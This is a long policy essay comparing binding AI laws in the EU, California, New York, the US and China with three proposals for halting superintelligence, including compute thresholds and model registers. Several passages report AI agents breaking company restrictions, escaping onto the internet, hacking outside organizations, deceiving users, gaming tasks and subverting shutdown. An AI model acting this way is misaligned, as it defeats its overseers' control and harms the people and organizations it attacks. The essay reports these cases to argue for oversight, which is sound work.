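# Existing frontier AI laws as partial first steps toward a halt on superintelligence

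## What a superintelligence halt would ask of national law

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Many AI companies openly aim to build it. A halt would stop that work by law but leave narrower AI legal, such as software that reads medical scans or runs a factory line. No country has enacted one. But since 2022 the United States, China, the European Union and the states of California and New York have adopted binding rules on advanced AI models, on services that use them, or on the chips that train them. Governments adopted these rules for other purposes, including public safety, control of online content and military advantage. Even so, some of them already do part of what a halt would require, and several advocates of a halt want to begin with similar national laws.

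Three published proposals describe what a full halt would require, so existing laws can be compared against them. The campaign group ControlAI has a plan called *A Narrow Path* and a short brief for governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, has drafted an international agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress.

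### Why some people want a halt

The case for a halt rests mostly on the claim that developers may be unable to control a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full report behind MIRI's draft. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the hundreds of billions or more numerical weights that determine a modern model's behavior. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model acts as it does, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Today's models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. If companies build far more capable systems by the same methods, those systems may pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and people might not get a second try. Once AI can do AI research,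 each generation may speed up the next, and substantially superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, given how strictly governments treat far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. They add that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so a person could favor one without believing the extinction argument.

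One argument for a law over companies' own restraint is the collective action problem that Scher and colleagues describe, in which a developer that stops alone expects its rivals to carry on. The bill's sponsors also cite an incident that came to light in July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly committed to stop or pause if the technology outran their safeguards, and the sponsors want to make such commitments binding. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar as saying that relying on voluntary commitments,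 set by each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry."

Many people disagree. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and other skeptics doubt that a superintelligent machine would have any drive to preserve itself. President Trump treats AI as a race with China that the United States has to win. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted a more measured approach. Scher and colleagues also list drawbacks: a halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, make some forms of authoritarian abuse possible, and burden industry and financial markets. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. That is why all three proposals reach beyond one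 country, even though much of what they ask for is domestic law.

### Three proposals

*A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan that ControlAI published in 2024, relies first on national law. Phase 0 consists of laws and institutions that countries could adopt immediately, with the aim that nobody builds superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing the national measures. In Phase 2, with the danger held off, researchers would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

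ControlAI's brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes what such a law might contain. Several countries have AI safety institutes, public bodies that study advanced models. ControlAI proposes turning them into independent regulators that could grant or withhold three kinds of license.

A developer would need a training license for any run above 10^25 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). It would have to submit a detailed plan for limiting the risks, including a procedure for shutting down any system that posed too much risk. Cloud companies and large data centers would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities so that a developer could not avoid the training license by renting computing power. Anyone building products on an already licensed model would need an application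 license. This license is meant to catch changes that make a model more capable than the version the regulator examined, and applications that did not significantly increase capability would get automatic approval.

Four prohibitions stand beside the licenses, and they would bind developers of models of any size:

- AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.
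- Systems must not escape their assigned environment. The regulator could forbid even authorized access to outside networks if it judged the access unsafe.
- AI systems must not improve or develop other AI systems.

A developer that broke one of these could lose its licenses, have its systems deleted by the regulator, and face criminal prosecution. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or an application. ControlAI's separate version for the United States, also titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes the agency in more detail. Under that version, the president would nominate commissioners from both parties for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency, much as drug makers' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration.

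MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement in November 2025, with the United States and China as the first parties and other countries to follow. A treaty of this kind binds governments, and a government can comply only by binding the companies on its territory. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. Each would also have to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research.

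The limits cover training, chips and research. Small training runs would remain unrestricted. For a larger run, the developer would submit a report with its code, data and estimated computation to a joint technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run on site, and the technical body could monitor and pause it. Training above a higher limit would be illegal, although the technical body could authorize certain specialized runs, such as those for narrow medical purposes.

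The chip rules exist because nobody can enforce a cap on training without knowing where the chips are. States would gather every cluster of AI chips worth roughly $500,000 or more at 2025 prices into monitored facilities. Chip factories would have to operate under monitoring or close. Sales and transfers of advanced chips would require tracking and approval, and a facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify its chips.

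A cap on computation weakens as researchers learn to get more out of each operation, so the draft also restricts research into methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or cut the computing power needed to reach them. The restrictions extend to work on more efficient AI chips and on decentralized training, which is harder to detect. MIRI's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information was secret from the moment anyone produced it.

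MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It sketches a sequence in which the two countries first track AI hardware and research at home and agree to share limited information. Later they tell each other about major training runs in advance, and after that they negotiate verifiable limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

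Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026, but it has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that by mid-November Casar was already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which is AI that designs and builds better AI.

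The bill as introduced goes much further. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines by performance beyond the human level or by the ability to bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A second, wider ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, whether the system is released publicly or used only inside a company. According to Reason, the first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

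Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw systems the leading companies already run, because the sponsors themselves have said today's models can automate research. The objection is hard to answer on the wording Reason quotes, since that ability alone triggers the ban, without proof of harm. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could spare medical software and still ban the best current chatbots.

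Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, in addition to the bans, work on systems above a set amount of training computation would stop immediately. It could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. From then on, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would have to get a charter from the department, submit a plan before development, and obtain final approval before public deployment.

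In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar say the new agency would also monitor frontier systems, meaning the most capable of their time, at every stage of their life. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who break the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty," or forced dissolution. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world.

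### The legal elements of a halt

The three proposals call for many of the same legal instruments under different names. Seven of these instruments are distinct enough to look for in other laws.

| Element | Definition | Examples in the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Register | A kept list of models, developers, chips or facilities that an authority can consult | Hardware tracking (ControlAI); tracked chips and reported training runs (MIRI) |
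| License | Permission an authority must give before an activity may start, and can refuse or revoke | Training, compute and application licenses (ControlAI); on-site approval of larger runs (MIRI); company charters (Stan) |
| License conditions | Duties a developer must meet to obtain a license and to keep it | Risk plans and shutdown procedures (ControlAI); access to code and data (MIRI) |
| Control of compute | Legal power over who may make, sell, hold or use large amounts of AI hardware | Customer checks at data centers (ControlAI); monitored chip facilities (MIRI); export controls (Sanders and Casar) |
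| Prohibition | A ban on an activity or a kind of system, which a developer cannot lift by applying for permission | Four banned kinds of system or behavior (ControlAI); the upper limit on training (MIRI); the ban on precursor traits (Reason) |
| Stop order | A binding government order to suspend, restrict or withdraw a particular model | Shutdown by the Safety Board (ControlAI); a pause during training (MIRI) |
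| Early warning | Duties and channels that bring a danger to an authority's notice while it can still act | Checks during training and protected whistleblowers (MIRI); monitoring at every stage (Sanders and Casar) |

Some measures are hard to classify. ControlAI classes its rule on safety cases as a prohibition, but a developer can satisfy it with a good enough argument, so in practice the rule works like a license condition that also applies to small models. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is better described as a temporary prohibition than as a stop order, because it covers a whole class of systems and the statute itself imposes it. A stop order concerns one model, and an official has to decide to issue it.

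Control of compute has its own row, separate from licensing, even though ControlAI's version is a license, because it binds different people: chipmakers, exporters, cloud companies and data center operators. They can notice a large training run, or refuse to serve it, even when the developer has told the authorities nothing.

### One training run under four rules

The table does not include notification, which means telling an authority about an activity that may go ahead without the authority's consent. Notification is easy to confuse with registration or licensing. To see the difference, suppose a developer has rented a data center and plans to train a new model from March 1 to the end of May. The developer expects it to outperform every model now on sale.

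Under a notification rule, a developer must tell the authority in advance how large a training run will be and when it will start. Training can begin on that date whether or not anyone has read the notice. If the notice alarms officials, they need a separate legal power to intervene.

A register turns such forms into a lasting record of the developer, the model, the data center and perhaps the number of chips. If the authority hears a rumor about a dangerous experiment, an official can find out within minutes who is training what and where to send an inspector. Registration alone doesn't give the authority the power to stop the run. The authority can also fill the register from other sources, such as records of chip sales, which might reveal a data center that the developer hadn't reported.

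Under a licensing system, the paperwork the developer files in February is an application. If the authority has not answered by March 1, the developer may not start this training run. The authority can refuse the application or approve it on conditions, such as a working shutdown procedure and an outside test of the half-trained model in mid-April. If the developer skips the test, the authority can revoke the license, which makes further training illegal.

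Under a prohibition, a developer cannot apply for permission and breaks the law by starting development, even if its safety work is good and the finished model turns out to be harmless. A ban that also covers funding, as the one on precursor traits does, could apply to the developer's investors too.

If officials fail to respond because they are slow, understaffed or undecided, a training run can go ahead under a notification rule but must wait under a licensing rule. This difference matters a great deal for a halt, because a new authority will probably have fewer experts than the companies it supervises.

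A cap on computation is easier to apply in advance than a ban on systems that surpass human abilities. Under a cap, the developer and the authority can both work out in February whether the planned run would be legal. Under a ban on capabilities, they may not know until someone tests the model in April or May, when the banned system may already exist. Such a ban therefore depends heavily on early warning and stop orders. Suppose the half-trained model finds a way onto the internet on April 10. An early-warning rule would require the developer to report this promptly, and the authority could use a stop order to suspend the run that same day, even if the developer had met every condition of its license.

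### The rules already enacted

Five sets of binding rules come closest to these elements. California and New York passed the two American laws on frontier models, and the federal rules in the table concern chips. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, and it takes effect at the start of 2027.

| Rule | Issued by | Whom it binds | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with the strictest duties for models that pose systemic risk | Act in force since August 1, 2024; these duties apply since August 2, 2025 |
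| SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | State of California | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on the large ones | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | State of New York | Large developers of frontier models | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Export controls on advanced AI chips | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), US Department of Commerce | Companies and people that export, re-export or transfer the listed chips | October 2022, with many changes since |
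| Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | August 15, 2023 |

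## Compute and revenue thresholds in the laws and in the halt plans

The EU, California and New York choose which models to regulate mainly by how much computation went into training them, and so do the plans for a halt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Any useful threshold is a compromise between what legislators worry about, such as dangerous capabilities, and what people can measure.

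### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are its numerical weights. A common estimate of the computation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

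For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the number of chips and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in five weeks.

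Outsiders often don't know a model's size or the length of its training run. In those cases, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, infers the computation from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could be above or below California's threshold. Regulators have a similar problem because existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

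### What each law counts

The EU uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from non-binding guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission regards a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative, so the rules can also cover a versatile model below it, and they don't cover a model above it that only transcribes speech.

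The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission but may try to rebut the presumption. The count is cumulative, and the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large training run onward. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

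California's threshold is ten times higher. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, since revoked. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold.

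Most of the law's duties, including the duty to publish a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

As Governor Hochul signed it, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. According to JD Supra, it also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also follows California on which models it covers, and California's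 law has no clause on distillation.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, which is a reasonable aim for a transparency law. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with rich investors and no products could train the largest model in the world and escape most of the duties in both states. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

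### The thresholds in the halt plans

ControlAI would require a license for training from 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, would also prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the thresholds in several proposals. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* has the same two limits. *How to Catch a GPU* lists *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a global "pause button," as prohibiting training above 10^25 FLOP, although the plan's text describes that figure as an initial ceiling that triggers higher scrutiny.

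MIRI's draft agreement sets by far the lowest thresholds. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Scher and colleagues use computation as a proxy for capability, which they would prefer to limit directly. They set the ceiling slightly below the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A hobbyist would not cross the 10^22 threshold by accident, since 16 H100s would take about a week to reach it.

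Arms control offers precedents for both choices. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a limit with little ambiguity. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what the naval powers already had, and they scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

The example run, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, fares very differently under these rules:

| Rule or plan | Threshold | Effect above the threshold | The example run |
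|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Duties for general-purpose models | Covered |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Covered, 20% over the line |
| California and New York | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for most duties | Transparency and incident reporting | Not covered, whatever the developer's revenue |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Training license | Needs a license |
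| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition | Below the ceiling |
| MIRI's draft | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 1,200 times over |
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Illegal, 12 times over |

Under MIRI's draft, a developer could legally train a 100-billion-parameter model on up to about 1.7 trillion tokens. The same model would not count as a frontier model under California law until it had been trained on about 167 trillion tokens.

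### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 others for which it cannot rule this out. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, on the speculative estimate above, have estimates over 10^26 on the list. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run it knows of. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the true totals are higher by now.

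The number of models that will exceed these thresholds is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It projects more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

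This is why the debate in Europe has been about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* they recommended raising it to 10^26. At that level, the example run would fall outside the EU's presumption too.

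### What training compute misses

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers use more compute, but as methods improve, more capable models can fall below it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the trend has held, a developer could match GPT-4 in 2026 with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even MIRI's ceiling.

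By the same arithmetic, MIRI's own safety margin shrinks over time. In December 2026, a training run at the 10^24 ceiling would achieve roughly what a run of 4 × 10^24 did at the August 2025 benchmark, and that is more computation than DeepSeek-V3's training used. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

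Multiplying parameters by training tokens can also understate the compute used in reinforcement learning. The formula assumes that a model reads through a fixed set of data, but in reinforcement learning the model also generates many attempts at each task. California avoids this problem by counting all the operations a developer uses, including those in reinforcement learning. The EU's one-third rule leaves more room for a second company, which could use almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP to improve the example model before taking on a provider's duties. MIRI would cap later training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed MIRI's main ceiling, many with publicly released weights. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they might prevent large improvements to them.

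Developers can also use more computation when a model runs, for instance by having it reason at length or try a problem many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's former one accounts for this. As an illustration rather than a measurement, the paper suggests that enough computation at run time might cut the training needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. If that is roughly right, a model at MIRI's ceiling could rival one at California's threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their draft focuses on training because controls on running models would be more invasive, but they warn that governments would need both once someone had trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running.

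Distillation can give a small model abilities that took far more compute to create than the small model's own training used. A developer might use 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the answers of one that took 10^26. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. That would close this loophole in the rule's text, but an inspector would still have to find out where the training data came from.

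### Judging capability and moving the line

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it can still cover a highly capable model trained with less compute than its threshold. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it.

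This power depends on officials using it, and the Commission has put other work first. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritized a review of the compute threshold for the year but de-prioritized systemic-risk criteria. If the Commission designates a model some months after its release, the provider still has to assess and reduce its risks from then on. But a halt would already have failed if officials first recognized a superintelligence from its test results.

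Legislators can also let another body change a threshold. The Commission can amend the thresholds in the EU AI Act by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. But the Act has no formula for updating them automatically, and as of April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

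MIRI's draft would allow much faster changes to thresholds. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Why a halt needs a lower or different line

Raising the threshold as the industry grows makes sense for a transparency law. California's aim is to learn about the most capable models without burdening companies with less capable ones, and its annual review is supposed to keep the definition at the frontier. A halt has to prevent a particular level of capability, however little computation it comes to require. Its threshold must start below the dangerous level and fall as methods improve. California's threshold of 10^26 would be a poor starting point, since developers could train models with eight times the computation of the example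 run without coming under the law.

By this reasoning, the 10^27 ceilings look too high. Epoch knew of no training run that had reached them. But frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a developer could have gone from Grok 4's level to the ceiling in roughly five months. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* therefore depend heavily on regulators refusing licenses below the ceiling.

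Lower thresholds are harder to enforce because more people can break them and smaller data centers are harder to find. A thousand H100s working at 40% of their top speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centers of about 10,000 H100s or more, but that one with 1,000 uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

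Limiting hardware avoids some of this difficulty. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, equivalent to 16 H100s, would need about two years at full speed to reach the ceiling. ControlAI would require licenses for data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s. Inspectors can check such a limit by counting chips, without knowing what anyone has trained on them.

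## Registers: EU notification of systemic-risk models and New York's developer registration

An authority enforcing a halt would need to know who was about to cross its threshold, whichever threshold it used, and so would need a register of every relevant model, developer and facility. The entries would have to arrive before training starts and describe things an inspector can check. For the run in the earlier examples, a useful entry would list the developer and its owners, the planned computation (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP), the dates (March 1 to the end of May), the address of the data center and the number of chips inside. That run needs about 3,800 H100s at 40% of their top speed. If an inspector counted 10,000, the developer could be doing about 2.6 times the declared computation.

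The EU AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission of their most powerful models, and New York will register the companies themselves.

### How notification works

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the notification procedure as of July 27, 2026. A provider must notify the Commission when its general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above the 10^25 threshold. The notification is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met."

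Those last words can bring the deadline forward by months. Suppose the developer settles on the model's size and training data on February 1. It can then calculate that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, so its notice is due by February 15, two weeks before training begins. If the duty began only when the running total passed the threshold, around May 16 at a steady pace, the notice could arrive as late as May 30, a day before the run ends.

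According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a company's duty to notify begins once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced. But the developer may still start on March 1 without waiting for a reply.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For the example run, that might be little more than the parameter count, the number of tokens and the resulting estimate. Article 52 does not ask where the developer will train the model or on which chips, and the model goes on file without a prior inspection. Providers simply contact the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, according to Sorbonne Université's copy of the Commission page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

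A provider can also argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Its examples include help with chemical or biological weapons and trouble controlling autonomous models. A provider might argue, for example, that badly run training had left its model far behind its rivals. The Act treats such cases as exceptional and puts the burden of proof on the provider. If the arguments fail, the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

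Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on these arguments. That is tolerable when the consequence is safety duties, but under a halt, officials would need to decide before the planned start date or have the power to make the developer wait.

The Commission can also designate a systemic-risk model that it learns about without being notified. It can do the same for a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The provider of a model designated on those criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

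These powers help with omissions that somebody has noticed. To learn of more omissions, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There is also a temporary gap, because providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the market before August 2, 2025. Many of the models on Epoch AI's list of large training runs are old enough to qualify for the later deadline.

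### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. It sets no date for publishing the first list. It also does not specify what each entry must contain, so a list of model names alone would probably satisfy it.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines for providers but not to a list of models. In September, it also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers, but that the Commission did not release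 the full list of recipients. Anyone trying to identify which models are probably above the threshold has to use outside estimates such as Epoch AI's, which have no legal status.

A halt could work with a confidential register, since the inspectors are the ones who need to read it, but publication lets outsiders spot what is missing. The Act separately requires providers to publish summaries of their training data. When enforcement began, researchers found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more models should have had one (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Nobody outside the Commission can make the same count for notifications.

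### Models kept in-house

A company's most dangerous model may be one it never sells. Developers often use new models internally for months before release, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4. They may also keep a model in-house permanently to speed up their research. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. The EU is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

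Whether a developer must notify the Commission of a model it uses only internally depends partly on the EU AI Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model "on the market" in the EU. For systems, it also covers "putting into service," which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The notification duty in Article 52 applies to models, so the developer can argue that it has placed nothing on the market and has nothing to notify.

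Two other passages support this reading. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, adds that the duties should apply once a model is on the market. The Huxiu article argues that the legislators had finished products in mind and so left a structural gap around models still in testing.

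Pistillo (2025) makes the fullest case for the other side in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Pistillo considers the question open but thinks the Act covers most internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company.

One of Pistillo's arguments is that a company could be making a new model available on the market when it gives the model to its own engineers. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market. Pistillo concedes that this reading does not follow the natural meaning of the phrase, and that it would erase most of the difference between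 placing something on the market and putting it into service.

A better argument relies on how companies use their models. Weights can do little on their own, so to automate research, a developer has to connect the model to code, computing power and other tools, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the duties begin when employees start using the system, even if no customer sees it.

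Recital 97 contains an exception for a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. This order suggests that the legislators did not want the exception to cover the most powerful models. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest.

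These arguments are persuasive about unreleased models in general, but less so about unreleased models in California. Article 3(11) refers to a provider's own use "in the Union," and Pistillo admits that the meaning of this phrase remains unclear. If an American company lets its staff in Dublin use an internal coding agent, the connection to the EU is fairly clear, but it is much weaker if only staff in San Francisco use the agent.

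Pistillo addresses some of these cases with Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers of a system whose output people use in the EU. It could apply if the San Francisco office sent the agent's research results to colleagues in Dublin. But that provision concerns AI systems, so deriving a duty to notify a model from it still relies on Recital 97, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

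So the Act probably covers an internal systemic-risk model that employees use in Europe, but it may well not cover one that stays entirely abroad. Andrš advises companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. That is sound advice for a company trying to stay within the law, but an authority enforcing a halt would need more certainty. The European Commission's guidelines cannot provide it because, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

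### The research and military exclusions

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, one of two exclusions for research, exempts research, testing and development of a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as temporary, ending when the company starts using the resulting model or system. It is unclear whether the exempt period includes all of a model's training.

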